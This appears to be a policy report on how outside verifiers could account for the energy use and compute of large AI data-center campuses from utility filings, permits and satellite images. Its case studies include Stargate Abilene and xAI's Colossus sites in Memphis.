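The earliest record of a campus is often its request for a grid connection, which gives a size, a location and a target date. These requests are a poor guide to how many data centers will be built, because many projects never get built and a developer can ask several utilities to serve the same one. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, describes special tariffs and other measures to weed out speculative projects. Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections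 from large load costs*, reports that the US Department of Energy told FERC in October 2026 that it would be useful to track continuously whether a project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled". The department was concerned with who should pay for new power plants, but the same tracking would give a verifier a list of campuses to expect.

Satellite images and utility figures are much more useful together than separately. In 2024 the city-owned utility in Memphis marked two substations for xAI's Colossus site on a satellite image, with capacities of 8 and 150 megawatts. Later images showed a third substation about the same size as the larger one, and the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. This matches the utility's statement that xAI had requested another 150 megawatts.

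The most detailed public records come from cases before state regulators. One concerns a campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Saline Township, Michigan. In October 2025 the utility, DTE Electric (2025), asked the state's Public Service Commission to approve two contracts with Green Chile Ventures. According to the application, this customer is a subsidiary of Oracle, and the site covers about 250 acres and has a maximum load of about 1.4 gigawatts. Demand would start rising in January 2027 and reach the maximum by that December. The supply contract runs until February 2045, and the customer can extend it twice by ten years. Few satellite images could give a verifier this much information, and the application became public more than a year before the first servers were due to start.

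DTE's filing contains much less about computing. It describes the business as the "management, storage, processing, and distribution of data", which would fit any data center. Outsiders knew of OpenAI's part in the project from an announcement the companies had made the day before. The Michigan Public Service Commission (2025) approved the contracts in December and gave a more exact load of 1,383 megawatts. The public could read only redacted contracts, though the commission's chair said that the commission had reviewed everything, according to Planet Detroit (2025). The state's attorney general tried to reopen the case to examine the full contracts, but the commission refused in March 2026, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General’s Efforts to Review DTE Data Center Contracts Rejected Again* (2026).

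Contracts like these set out how much power a customer may use and what it must pay for. Under the Saline contract, the customer pays demand charges, which depend on peak power, as if its peak were at least 80 percent of the contracted capacity, or 1,106 megawatts at full size. A campus that peaked at 300 megawatts would therefore pay the same demand charges as one that peaked at 1,100, and only their energy charges would differ. Running at full capacity all year, the campus would use 12.1 million megawatt-hours. At 60 to 80 percent of capacity, the range that Epoch AI considers typical, it would use between 7.3 and 9.7 million. An outsider can't learn from the contract where in that range actual use will fall, or whether half the halls will be empty.

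A power purchase agreement, in which a company commits to buy the output of a particular power plant for many years, is an even less direct measure of how much electricity a campus uses. The plant may be in another state, and the amount bought depends on how much the plant generates. Under Saline's second contract, DTE will build batteries with a capacity of up to the campus's maximum load, and the customer will pay for them and receive the money they earn in the regional power market. These batteries appear in the campus's paperwork but will charge and discharge in response to the market, so counting them in the campus's energy balance would be a mistake unless they are behind its meter.

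### What stays confidential

The utility Entergy asked Louisiana regulators to approve three gas plants to supply Hyperion, a campus Meta is building in the state, but the campus's load is not public. *Direct Testimony of Catherine Kunkel*, an expert statement in that case, gives the load in megawatts, but the public version redacts the number. When Entergy later reported that Meta had increased the load, it redacted the size of the increase, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Entergy Doesn’t Want Louisianans to Know How Expensive this Gas Project Could Be*.

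Louisiana regulators approved Entergy's three plants for Meta's data center in August 2025, with a combined capacity of 2,262 megawatts (S&P Global, *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center*, 2025). In April 2026 Entergy applied for seven more of the same size, which would bring the total for one campus to 7,540 megawatts (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Meta Hides Data Center Info As it Pushes More Risks to Entergy's Customers*). A judge ordered Meta to hand over its actual load and other figures, but in August the commission overruled the judge by three votes to one (Alliance for Affordable Energy, *Commission rules Meta can withhold critical data center information*, 2026; the Alliance was one of the groups that had asked for the figures). Outsiders can still guess at the load from the plants' capacity, but they could be wrong by a gigawatt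 or more, because utilities build spare capacity to cover breakdowns and existing plants can also contribute.

Customers' names are often hidden too, at least at first. Developers sign through subsidiaries with names like Green Chile Ventures or, for Hyperion, Laidley, and many ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. The owner can also change without any change to the file. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, said in a motion citing the *Wall Street Journal* that a joint venture set up by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80 percent of Hyperion, probably before the regulators voted on the first three plants. Securities filings sometimes help identify owners, but listed companies tend to report their leases and power commitments as company-wide totals.

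Meter readings are the hardest records to get because utilities generally treat an individual customer's usage as private. Regulators in some states, including Illinois and Colorado, have used a "15/15" rule for publishing combined figures, under which a group must contain at least 15 customers, none of which accounts for more than 15 percent of the total. A gigawatt campus would exceed that 15 percent limit in almost any group. FERC's rules also keep detailed engineering plans of the grid secret because of the risk of sabotage, but they don't restrict information that gives only the general location of equipment.

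Most of this secrecy applies to the public, not the state. Michigan's commission read the full contracts, and any government could pass a law giving itself access to meter data. The difficulty for an international agreement is getting the same records to a foreign verifier.

### Reporting duties in Europe and the United States

The European Union already collects some of the data an energy account would need. Since 2024, its Energy Efficiency Directive and a related regulation have required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report to a European database every year. Operators report each site's name, owner, location, installed IT power and total energy consumption, among other things. The European Commission publishes only national and EU-wide totals and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection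 are exempt. That exemption would hardly be acceptable in an agreement on AI, but the reporting threshold is low enough to cover every large campus.

As of early December 2026, the United States had no federal duty of this kind in force. In March, the US Energy Information Administration, or EIA (2026), started three voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area. It identified 196 companies and asked each to report on the energy use of at least one data center. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Information is Power* (2026) argues for a mandatory system, partly because researchers have too little primary data. Their estimates of the energy used by a single chatbot query, for example, range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours.

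On November 27 the EIA proposed an annual survey of data centers of 1 megawatt or more, with about 1,400 respondents. The public can comment until January 26, 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒, explains that campuses of several buildings that share power and cooling would also have to report. The survey's unit would therefore be close to the electrical definition of a site. The same article reports that FERC has approved a plan for utilities to enter customers of 50 megawatts or more in a register of large loads in the PJM region. The register would help a verifier find campuses and the survey would give their annual energy use, but neither would show when during the year a campus ran at full power.

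### Reading a campus in China

Images work much the same way in China as in Texas, but outsiders have far fewer documents to compare them with. Chinese substations are often inside rectangular buildings with only the cables visible, so an analyst can't count the transformers. Substations in the UAE may be indoors too, because of the heat. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China's biggest data center tenant files no annual report with US securities regulators, and that several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares. Published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15.

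Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of how much outsiders can learn from images when little paperwork is available. It has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, excludes the north zone because it has far fewer cooling towers than the others, too few for racks of powerful AI chips. That leaves four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling, and the report uses the cooling model to estimate their IT power at 286 megawatts.

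They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image seems to show water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, some of the fans have colored "ghosts". A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves a separate trace in each color. By these signs, three of the four buildings were in operation by August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the land clearing to October 2023 and lists the first building as running by June 2025, the second by May 2026 and the third by August. Since Epoch AI had only seven high-resolution images of the campus, each date could be late by weeks or months.

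For the fourth building, a local government notice provided some of the information that permits provide in the United States. According to the notice, the building passed a completion filing around September 23. Epoch AI added three months for installing servers and estimated that the building would open in late December. A fifth AI building was under construction but had no published schedule, so Epoch AI projected an opening date of February 2028 based on how long earlier buildings took.

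The power estimate also depends partly on how many server racks are in use, which satellites can't see. The directory puts the four buildings at 216 megawatts, about 76 percent of what their cooling could support, because about that share of racks across the Horinger district is reportedly in use. If this campus is fuller than its neighbors, it has more chips than estimated. For the three buildings already running, Cottier and Bye estimate 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. This estimate would be precise enough to rank Horinger well below the largest American campuses, but not to check a declaration to the nearest ten thousand chips.

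The owner of the chips at Horinger is known, but ownership is less certain at another campus in Inner Mongolia, which has an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes the chips there as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the company behind TikTok.

### A secret programme seen through its power supply

Intelligence agencies have worked from weaker evidence than this. *The Decryption of a Picture*, a 1967 article by Lowenhaupt that the CIA later declassified, describes an attempt to measure the Soviet nuclear programme by its electricity use. Uranium enrichment plants need enormous amounts of power, and their output is proportional to the power they use. In 1958 a Soviet magazine printed a photograph of the control room for the power grid in the Urals, where there were several secret plants. The photograph showed a wall-sized diagram of the grid behind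 the operators, but censors had covered the names and the meters.

Charles Reeves, a CIA analyst who had once run Boston's power supply, identified one hydroelectric station by the pattern of its transmission lines, which a Soviet trade journal had published. He then drew on more than a hundred Soviet articles, reports from returned prisoners of war and pictures taken from balloons. By April 1959 he had concluded that the enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk received 1,000 megawatts, give or take 15 percent. That summer a U-2 spy plane photographed the site, and the pictures showed that his estimate was about 10 percent too high.

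This is better than Epoch AI can usually promise from counting fans, but it took eight months of work on a single region. Reeves could also assume that a known enrichment plant used its power for enrichment. Nobody at the agency knew the purpose of a closed complex farther north. Reeves worked out that it used up to 100 megawatts, but he could not determine its purpose from that figure. The U-2 photographs showed that it was a factory and store for nuclear weapons.

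## Who is inside the boundary when a campus has several owners? The case of Stargate Abilene

Stargate Abilene, in west Texas, is one of the largest AI campuses in operation, with about a million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI trains and runs its models there, but Oracle owns the chips, a joint venture owns the eight buildings, and a power developer called Lancium owns the land. Microsoft will soon have two more buildings next door, from the company that built the first eight. The public record on Abilene is unusually good, so a verifier who could not account for the compute here would struggle almost anywhere else.

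### The feeds

The account starts with a list of every way power can enter the campus. The older grid connection is a 138-kilovolt substation with a capacity of 200 megawatts. Work on it began in May 2022, when the site was still meant for cryptocurrency mining, according to *Abilene Data Center Development*, a project page by the contractor Mortenson. Mortenson enlarged the substation in late 2024, partly by moving in a transformer from another substation nearby. If a verifier had listed the equipment at both substations that summer, both lists would have been out of date by the new year.

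The second connection is a 1-gigawatt, 345-kilovolt substation. Mortenson started building it in spring 2025, energised the first transformer on December 19 and had the whole substation live by March 10, 2026. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Epoch AI's dated history of the site, reports that the substation "looks close to completion" in January and looks complete only in late July, more than four months after it could run at full capacity. It may have looked unfinished partly because three of its five main transformers were temporary and Mortenson was still replacing them. For a large substation, the utility's energisation date is much better evidence of when it entered service than a photograph is.

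The third feed is the 360-megawatt gas plant, which Crusoe (2025), the developer of the buildings, describes as backup. *Stargate Abilene*, a profile by the energy data company Cleanview, uses satellite images to date the plant's construction from December 2024 to January 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a visit in 2025, "We're burning gas to run this data center". Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* describes thermal pictures its reporters took in late March 2026, which show one of the ten turbines running. That could have been a routine test or part of the normal supply.

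Fuel deliveries would not settle the matter either, so the account needs a meter on the plant's output. The plant's owner wants permission to burn diesel in five of the turbines for up to 200 hours a year each, according to TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*, a notice from the Texas air regulator.

*765 kV* (2025), a presentation by the developer Lancium filed with the state's utility commission, reports that ERCOT and the local transmission utility, AEP, had approved the full 1,200 megawatts of grid supply. The gas plant brings the total to 1,560 megawatts. The list of power sources should also include the 62 backup diesel generators. It may have to grow, because Lancium's chief executive said in September 2025 that the company would build "probably the country's largest solar project and the country's largest battery" to serve the site, S&P Global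 reported.

### The build-out, step by step

Epoch AI estimates when each building began operating and credits each with 103 megawatts of IT power.

| Date | Buildings running | IT power | Evidence for the date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | Satellite image; Crusoe's announcement that the first phase was live |
| December 24, 2025 | 1–2 | 206 MW | Completion date in a state filing; image from January |
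| May 23, 2026 | 1–4 | 412 MW | Image from March; Oracle's statement in April; an allowance of one month |
| September 10, 2026 | 1–6 | 618 MW | Oracle's statement to investors |
| November 1, 2026 | 1–8 | 824 MW (estimated) | Extrapolation from the progress of Building 3 |

Crusoe's announcement in September 2025 covered a first phase of two buildings. Epoch AI counted only one, because the image showed parked cars at Building 1 but trucks and construction equipment at Building 2. Others accepted the announcement. Cleanview lists 200 megawatts as energised that month, and PFI's *DC deals go short* (2026), an article in a project finance journal, describes two buildings as operational. For three months, outside estimates of how much of the campus was operating could therefore differ by a factor of two.

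The December date comes from the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation (TDLR), which registers large building projects so that it can check access for disabled people. Developers often file once for the shell of a building and again for the interior. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI infrastructure, lists both filings for the first two buildings. The shell of Building 1 was due in May 2025 and its interior in September, so a verifier who used the shell filing would have expected the building to be finished four months too early.

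TDLR's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) for Building 3 lists a planned completion date of March 21, 2026. In an image from three days later, the building looks finished but has few cars outside, and on April 22 Oracle was still reporting only 200 megawatts in operation. Epoch AI therefore settled on late May.

Even that may be slightly early for Building 4. Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered 131,000 chips to the campus in its latest quarter, 1.9 times as many as in the quarter before, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. That implies about 69,000 chips from March to May and 200,000 over the six months. Each building holds up to 50,000, according to Converge Digest, so 200,000 would fill Buildings 3 to 6. But 69,000 would not have filled Buildings 3 and 4 by the end of May unless some of their chips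 had arrived before March.

The September figure has the best evidence. Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer, "representing 618 megawatts and 75% of total capacity". Six weeks earlier, Epoch AI had listed Buildings 5 to 8 as structurally complete but not confirmed to be operating, so the images had not shown which of them would start operating next. "Delivered" is ambiguous, but Epoch AI takes it to mean that the chips are installed and ready, since Oracle owns the chips rather than the buildings.

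The last step is the weakest. In March, Building 8 looked about as far along as Building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI assumed that Building 3 opened in April, seven months after reaching that stage, and so estimated that Building 8 would open in early November. But Epoch AI's own timeline has Building 3 opening in late May, which would move Building 8's opening to late November. Oracle gave investors no date for the last two buildings.

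### Six estimates of one building

The 824 megawatts are IT power, but the meters at the boundary record facility power. Epoch AI compared six estimates based on reported power, chips and cooling, and they range from 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power per building. Epoch AI judged 147 the most trustworthy and consistent figure, though that is well below the middle of the range. It fits the rest of the evidence. Eight buildings at 147 megawatts would need 1,176, just under the approved grid supply of 1,200, and the implied peak PUE of 1.43 is close to what Epoch AI assumes for developers like Crusoe.

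The estimates agree, but some of them are probably not independent, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. Crusoe's impact report for 2024 gave both a power capacity and a number of chips. Fifty thousand chips at 1.2 kilowatts each, plus Epoch AI's usual 74 percent for the rest of the servers and the network, come to 104 megawatts of IT power, almost exactly the 103 that Crusoe reported. That match mostly shows that Crusoe's own figures are consistent. Oracle's 618 megawatts is exactly six times 103, so it looks like a multiple of the same design figure, not a meter reading. The cooling estimate is more independent, because anyone can count fans in a photograph, but its error is also larger.

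Comparing six estimates might expose a large error like the one at Fairwater, but it is a weak check on a declaration. The estimates for the eight buildings range from 1,112 to 1,520 megawatts. The difference of about 400 megawatts is more than two buildings would draw. The size of the feeds doesn't narrow this range, because the grid and gas plant together could supply 384 megawatts more than the eight buildings need at capacity. A verifier who knew only the size of the feeds could not rule out a ninth and a tenth building.

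Epoch AI judged that the older 200-megawatt substation was enough for Buildings 1 and 2 in the first winter, although together they would draw 294 megawatts at capacity. It could have been enough if the buildings ran at about two-thirds of capacity, which is normal. The 2024 expansion may also have raised the substation's limit, or the gas turbines may have covered the difference. Monthly readings from the substation and the gas plant would have resolved this.

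### Who should sign the declaration?

Several companies handle the power that runs OpenAI's models, and none of them could fill in a complete declaration alone.

| Party | Part in the campus | What it is best placed to report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lancium | Owns the land; developed the grid connections | Energy through the substations |
| Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association | Holds permits for the gas plant | The plant's output and fuel |
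| Joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure | Owns the buildings | Leases |
| Crusoe | Develops and operates the site | Wiring diagram, site plan, energy used by each building |
| Oracle | Leases the buildings; owns the chips | Chips installed, and who rents them |
| OpenAI | Uses the chips | What the chips compute |

The Master Association is the hardest of these to identify. Its name suggests a body shared by the campus's property owners. A draft of TCEQ's *Federal Operating Permit* names it as the permit holder but requires the records to be kept at another company, Abilene DC 1 LLC, in Denver. The ownership table in Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* lists the association as its own parent, so the plant's ownership can't be traced any further through that database.

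The chain can also change while the campus stays the same. Oracle originally planned to lease the site and sublet it to Microsoft, which would have provided it to OpenAI, according to Construction Owners. Microsoft apparently dropped out after Stargate was announced in January 2025. A verifier would not have learned this from state filings, because the one for Building 3, registered that February, lists the tenant as "Not Assigned".

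If an agreement bound only Crusoe, Crusoe could report every meter reading honestly and still not know what the chips were doing. An agreement that bound only OpenAI would miss any hall that Oracle rented to another company. Oracle is the best single signatory because it leases all eight buildings, owns the chips and knows who pays for them. Oracle also told investors that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had been trained at Abilene, which no permit or photograph could have revealed. But Oracle doesn't control the substations or the gas plant.

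It would be better to bind three companies, each for what it controls: Crusoe for the boundary and its meters, Oracle for the chips and their tenants, and OpenAI for the workloads. Lancium and the Master Association would have to give Crusoe their readings. The verifier could then compare the accounts at each handover, as nuclear inspectors do when one plant ships material to another. Crusoe would report the energy delivered to a building, and Oracle would report the energy received. A tenant that pays for its electricity has a good reason to complain if Crusoe's figure is too high, but neither company would have much reason to correct the figures if both were too low.

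### The expansion that changed hands

In September 2025 Oracle and OpenAI announced plans to add about 600 megawatts at Abilene. Land clearing for two more buildings began that November. On March 6, 2026, OpenAI's head of computing infrastructure, Sachin Katti, said the company had decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) attributed the decision to drawn-out negotiations over financing and to OpenAI's changing needs, and reported that Meta was considering the site, with help from the chipmaker Nvidia. Three weeks later Crusoe announced that the tenant would be Microsoft, a change that satellite images of the cleared land would not have shown.

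Press reports disagreed about the size of the expansion OpenAI had given up. PFI put it at 800 megawatts. Argus Media's *Stargate stall shows ERCOT's planning problem* (2026) put it at 600 megawatts but described the site as having up to 5 gigawatts under development, apparently because it counted a 4.5-gigawatt commitment that Oracle and OpenAI are spreading over several sites.

Crusoe (2026) describes Microsoft's campus as "adjacent" to the existing one. O'Brien (2026), in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*, reports for the Associated Press that Microsoft and OpenAI will be on the same tract of land. Microsoft's two buildings are to have 336 megawatts of IT power each and to share their own 900-megawatt gas plant, with batteries. Crusoe expects to energise the first building in mid-2027. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* estimates from state filings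 that the two will be operational in September and November 2027. Crusoe gives the capacity of the whole site as 2.1 gigawatts. This is facility power, though O'Brien calls it "computing capacity". The planned IT power of all ten buildings totals 1,496 megawatts.

The public record does not show whether Microsoft's campus will share a grid connection with Stargate. Crusoe describes the new plant as "behind-the-meter", which implies that Microsoft's campus will have a utility meter too, but neither the announcement nor O'Brien's report identifies a substation. The existing connections could supply little power to Microsoft while Stargate was running at capacity, because Stargate's eight buildings would leave only 24 of the approved 1,200 megawatts. They could still serve as a backup. To get a larger supply, Crusoe or Lancium would have to apply to ERCOT again, and a verifier could ask to see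 that request.

Power could also flow between the two campuses without passing through the grid. In its summary of Crusoe's application for 41 more turbines, TCEQ describes their purpose as "onsite consumption in data center buildings" but doesn't specify whose buildings. The turbines total 1,398 megawatts, about 500 more than the plant announced for Microsoft. Some of the extra turbines may be spares for maintenance, but the verifier would want to see where their cables go.

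### How many accounts?

The four definitions of a site give different answers here, and in most cases one missing fact could change the answer.

| Definition | Likely number of accounts | What would change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electrical | 2 | 1 if Microsoft's buildings share a connection with Stargate; 3 if Stargate's substations count separately |
| Environmental | 1 | 2 if regulators find that different companies control the gas plants |
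| Geographic | 1 | 2 if the owner of the chips counts as the owner of the site |
| Networked | 2 | 1 if a fast link joins the campuses |

Under the electrical definition, Stargate is probably one account despite its two substations. Lancium describes them as "highly interconnected", and ERCOT's wording allows a site to have more than one point of interconnection. Microsoft's campus is a second account if it has its own connection.

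The air regulator comes closest to treating everything as one site. Crusoe's application for the new turbines has the same site number and coordinates as the Master Association's existing plant. The draft operating permit describes the site's business as "Data Processing, Hosting, and Related Services", so the regulator seems to regard the turbines as part of a data center rather than as a separate power station. But a shared site number in a state register doesn't prove common control, and the two sets of turbines are filed under different names.

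Epoch AI's geographic rule, taken literally, puts all ten buildings in one entry, because they are side by side and Crusoe operates them. Epoch AI nevertheless keeps two entries in its database, one for Oracle's chips and one for Microsoft's. This is sensible for research on who has how much computing power, but the parties to a treaty would have to write the exception into the text.

The network definition separates the tenants most clearly, but its boundary may extend beyond Abilene. Oracle (2025) says that the networking system behind the Abilene cluster can connect hundreds of thousands of chips "across multiple data centers". Oracle is already building another gigawatt campus in nearby Shackelford County. If it linked the two campuses, the network definition would count them as one, even though only the public grid would connect them electrically.

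For an energy account, the safest choice is one outer boundary around everything Crusoe operates on the tract, with a meter on each of the ten buildings and both gas plants. This account would still be correct if a cable turned out to connect the two campuses, which would make separate accounts for each campus wrong. Microsoft and OpenAI are competitors, so they would probably insist on reporting to the verifier separately, and the building meters make that possible.

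A single boundary would also include buildings that are hard to assign to a company. In December 2025 a developer registered a plan with TDLR to fit out an office and data hall in a building called "Campus Core", one street number away from Building 3. It has about a quarter of Building 3's floor space and is due in June 2027. It is unclear from the name whether the hall is for Oracle, Microsoft or somebody else, but its power would still have to come through a meter on the list.

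## What happens to the boundary when a campus makes its own power? The case of xAI in Memphis

At Stargate Abilene, the approved grid supply could run all eight buildings, so the utility's meters would measure most of the energy. In Memphis, Tennessee, the utility's meter measured almost none of the energy used at Colossus 2, the newer of xAI's two large campuses there. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, merged with his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and now also uses the name SpaceXAI. It started both Colossus 2 and the older campus, Colossus 1, on mobile gas generators because utilities had told it to expect to wait years for the grid power it wanted.

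### Colossus 1: turbines before permits

Colossus 1 occupies a former appliance factory. According to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile of both campuses, the first mobile generators arrived in June 2024 and the first chips started running in September. Substantial grid power came later. The city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), buys its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company. Any use above 100 megawatts needs TVA's approval, according to West Kentucky Star's *TVA board meets in Murray; approves more power for Musk supercomputer*. TVA's board approved 150 megawatts for xAI in November 2024 (Saad 2024, *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement*), about two months after the campus began running.

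MLGW was delivering the 150 megawatts by May 2025. Cleanview concluded from satellite images that the substation for the other 150 xAI had requested is complete, which would bring the available grid supply to 300 megawatts. But Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), citing the Memphis *Commercial Appeal*, puts MLGW's combined supply to both Memphis campuses at less than 160 megawatts in August 2026. The two figures could both be right if xAI has the second substation but isn't using it much, though only meter readings could confirm that.

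The turbines were on the site before any official record of them. Campaigners noticed them within months of the June 2024 announcement. In January 2025 an xAI affiliate called CTC Property applied for a permit for 15 turbines. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that in April the Southern Environmental Law Center published thermal images showing more than 30 in operation. In July the county issued a permit for only the 15, although aerial photographs had shown as many as 35.

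A verifier who relied on permits would therefore have counted no turbines for the first year, and then fewer than half of the largest number seen there. County officials held that the temporary turbines didn't require a permit, so this undercount could happen without anyone filing anything false.

Relying on turbines alone would have led to a different mistake. As the grid supply grew, Colossus 1, whose computing capacity Anthropic now rents, moved much of its demand to the grid, and xAI removed the temporary turbines. By May 2026 Cleanview could find only 12, with a combined capacity of 198 megawatts. Someone who had counted 35 in 2025 might have thought that the campus was winding down.

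The utility's meter could be misleading in the same way over a few hours. Hardiman's *TVA board to vote on powering xAI* cites a person familiar with the company's thinking who said xAI planned to be "fully interruptible", cutting its grid load to zero whenever TVA's system was under stress. All the chips could keep running on the site's turbines and batteries while the meter read zero.

### Colossus 2: half a megawatt at the meter

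In March 2025 xAI bought a warehouse of about a million square feet on Tulane Road, near the Mississippi border. 512 Pixels' *xAI Receives Approval to Run Natural Gas Turbines in Southaven* quotes a July 22 statement from MLGW, which said it was supplying the site with "around .5 MW" under an ordinary service agreement and was not powering the supercomputer. Half a megawatt is about what 400 American households use.

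Analysts could already tell that the building would need far more power. In an image from August 22, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, counted 119 air-cooled chillers there, enough for roughly 200 megawatts of cooling. The image showed no substation or turbines. The power plant was across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had bought a former Duke Energy plant in July. Medium-voltage lines connected it to the data center.

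Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates the campus's IT power at 239 megawatts in October 2025, 490 in April 2026 and 946 in June 2026. The October figure is nearly 480 times MLGW's half megawatt, though the two figures come from different months, and in July xAI had only begun to install servers. But in May 2026, when about 490 megawatts of IT power were in operation, Cleanview still found no utility supply for the supercomputer. Cleanview also says Colossus 2 has only a small domestic gas line, so the gas company's records for the address would have looked unremarkable too.

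An accounting boundary that starts from the utility connection would have left out one of the largest AI campuses in the world. Some of the grid rules now being drafted would also have left it out. NERC's draft covers sites that draw power from the bulk grid, so it probably would not have applied to Colossus 2 during its first year.

That is about to change, but it is unclear by how much. On August 20, 2026, TVA's board approved a load of more than 100 megawatts for MZX Tech, the xAI affiliate that owns the site. xAI is to build the lines and transformers itself and has not published a schedule. On November 29, Musk posted that xAI was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA at 500 kilovolts and that this would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power". Voltgrid News found no confirmation of that figure from TVA or MLGW, and no sign that the line was live.

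MLGW's total of less than 160 megawatts for the two campuses is therefore still the best evidence for the current grid supply. If Colossus 1 takes the 150 megawatts it had in 2025, less than 10 megawatts is left for Colossus 2.

MZX Tech will buy power directly from TVA rather than through MLGW. MLGW's meter on Tulane Road could therefore still read half a megawatt after TVA starts delivering a gigawatt. A verifier would have to ask every utility that could serve the site, not just MLGW.

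### Counting the turbines

The best account of how the Southaven plant grew is Earthjustice's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), which the group's lawyers sent on behalf of the civil rights organization NAACP. It draws on emails between xAI and the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that the lawyers got through public records requests. Together with later counts, they give this sequence:

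| Date | Record | Turbines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 25, 2025 | xAI's email to the state regulator | "Portable" turbines, number not given |
| Mid-August 2025 | Emails from xAI's consultant | 3 on site, 16 planned |
| September 10, 2025 | Email from the consultant | 18 planned, 400.5 MW |
| October 31, 2025 | Aerial and thermal photographs | 18 on site, at least 9 running |
| Late January 2026 | Floodlight's thermal drone images | 27 on site, 15 running |
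| February 13, 2026 | Notice of intent to sue | At least 27, at least 495 MW |
| March 10, 2026 | State air permit | 41 permanent units, about 1.2 GW |
| After the April 2026 lawsuit | Regulator's count | 46 temporary units |
| Mid-May 2026 | Cleanview's count from satellite images | 59 temporary units, about 1.3 GW |

The plan for August was out of date by September, and again by December, when the consultant announced nine more turbines. The regulator counted 46 turbines, more than the plaintiffs had believed were there, so the state had information that the public did not. Cleanview's images then showed 13 more. At this pace, even a quarterly declaration could have missed several hundred megawatts.

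The capacities are also less certain than the counts. The consultant initially gave 400.5 megawatts for the first 18 turbines and later gave figures that add up to 354. Everyone agreed that the turbines were there, but the difference of 46 megawatts would be enough to run a fairly large data center. A turbine's rated output depends on its exact model and on conditions such as air temperature, so a verifier would need to know which rating a declaration uses.

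The permit is the easiest of these records to misread. It covers 41 turbines (17 of 16.5 megawatts, 16 of 35 and 8 of 50) with a total capacity of about 1,240 megawatts, but in May 2026 xAI had not installed any of them. The 59 turbines in the satellite images were separate machines that the permit did not cover. A verifier who treated the permit as an inventory would have got roughly the right total capacity, but only by coincidence.

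### The permit and the lawsuit

*xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports that roughly 20 turbines were already powering Colossus 2 when Mississippi issued the permit in March. The Southern Environmental Law Center appealed in April. xAI had started building the permanent plant by August, Nashville Scene reported. After a hearing on November 9 and 10, the state's permit board upheld the permit, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026).

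The lawsuit is about the temporary turbines. In July 2025 the state regulator agreed with xAI that they needed no permit as long as each stayed on its trailer and left the site within 12 months. The NAACP sued in April 2026 and asked for an emergency injunction in May. xAI answered that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines.

*xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that on October 30 Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources". The US Justice Department had also tried to end the case. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) explains that the judge let the federal government join the case but not end it. The court has yet to decide whether xAI broke the law.

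The department based its case partly on national security and the military's use of Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). A government that makes this argument against a civil rights group would probably make it against foreign inspectors too. The parties to an AI agreement would need to settle in advance whether a campus with military users and its power plant are each open to inspection.

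The exemption matters for an energy account mainly because it kept records from being made. Earthjustice points out that turbines without a permit aren't required to have emissions monitoring, so the public can't check what the consultant told the state. That monitoring would have helped a verifier, because emissions depend on how much a turbine runs.

The 12-month limit also applied to each turbine separately. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that the first turbines arrived on August 1, 2025, and that dozens of temporary turbines were still powering the expansion more than a year later. A photograph can't show whether they were the same turbines. An operator might restart the 12 months by swapping a trailer-mounted turbine for an identical one, and a verifier would need serial numbers to detect the swap.

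### Drawing the line around the power plant

The energy balance closes again once the boundary includes the Southaven plant and the batteries. Suppose that in a 30-day month the utility's meter records a steady half megawatt, which adds up to 360 megawatt-hours. The turbines send out 500,000 megawatt-hours, nothing flows back to the grid, and the batteries hold 500 megawatt-hours more at the end of the month than at the start.

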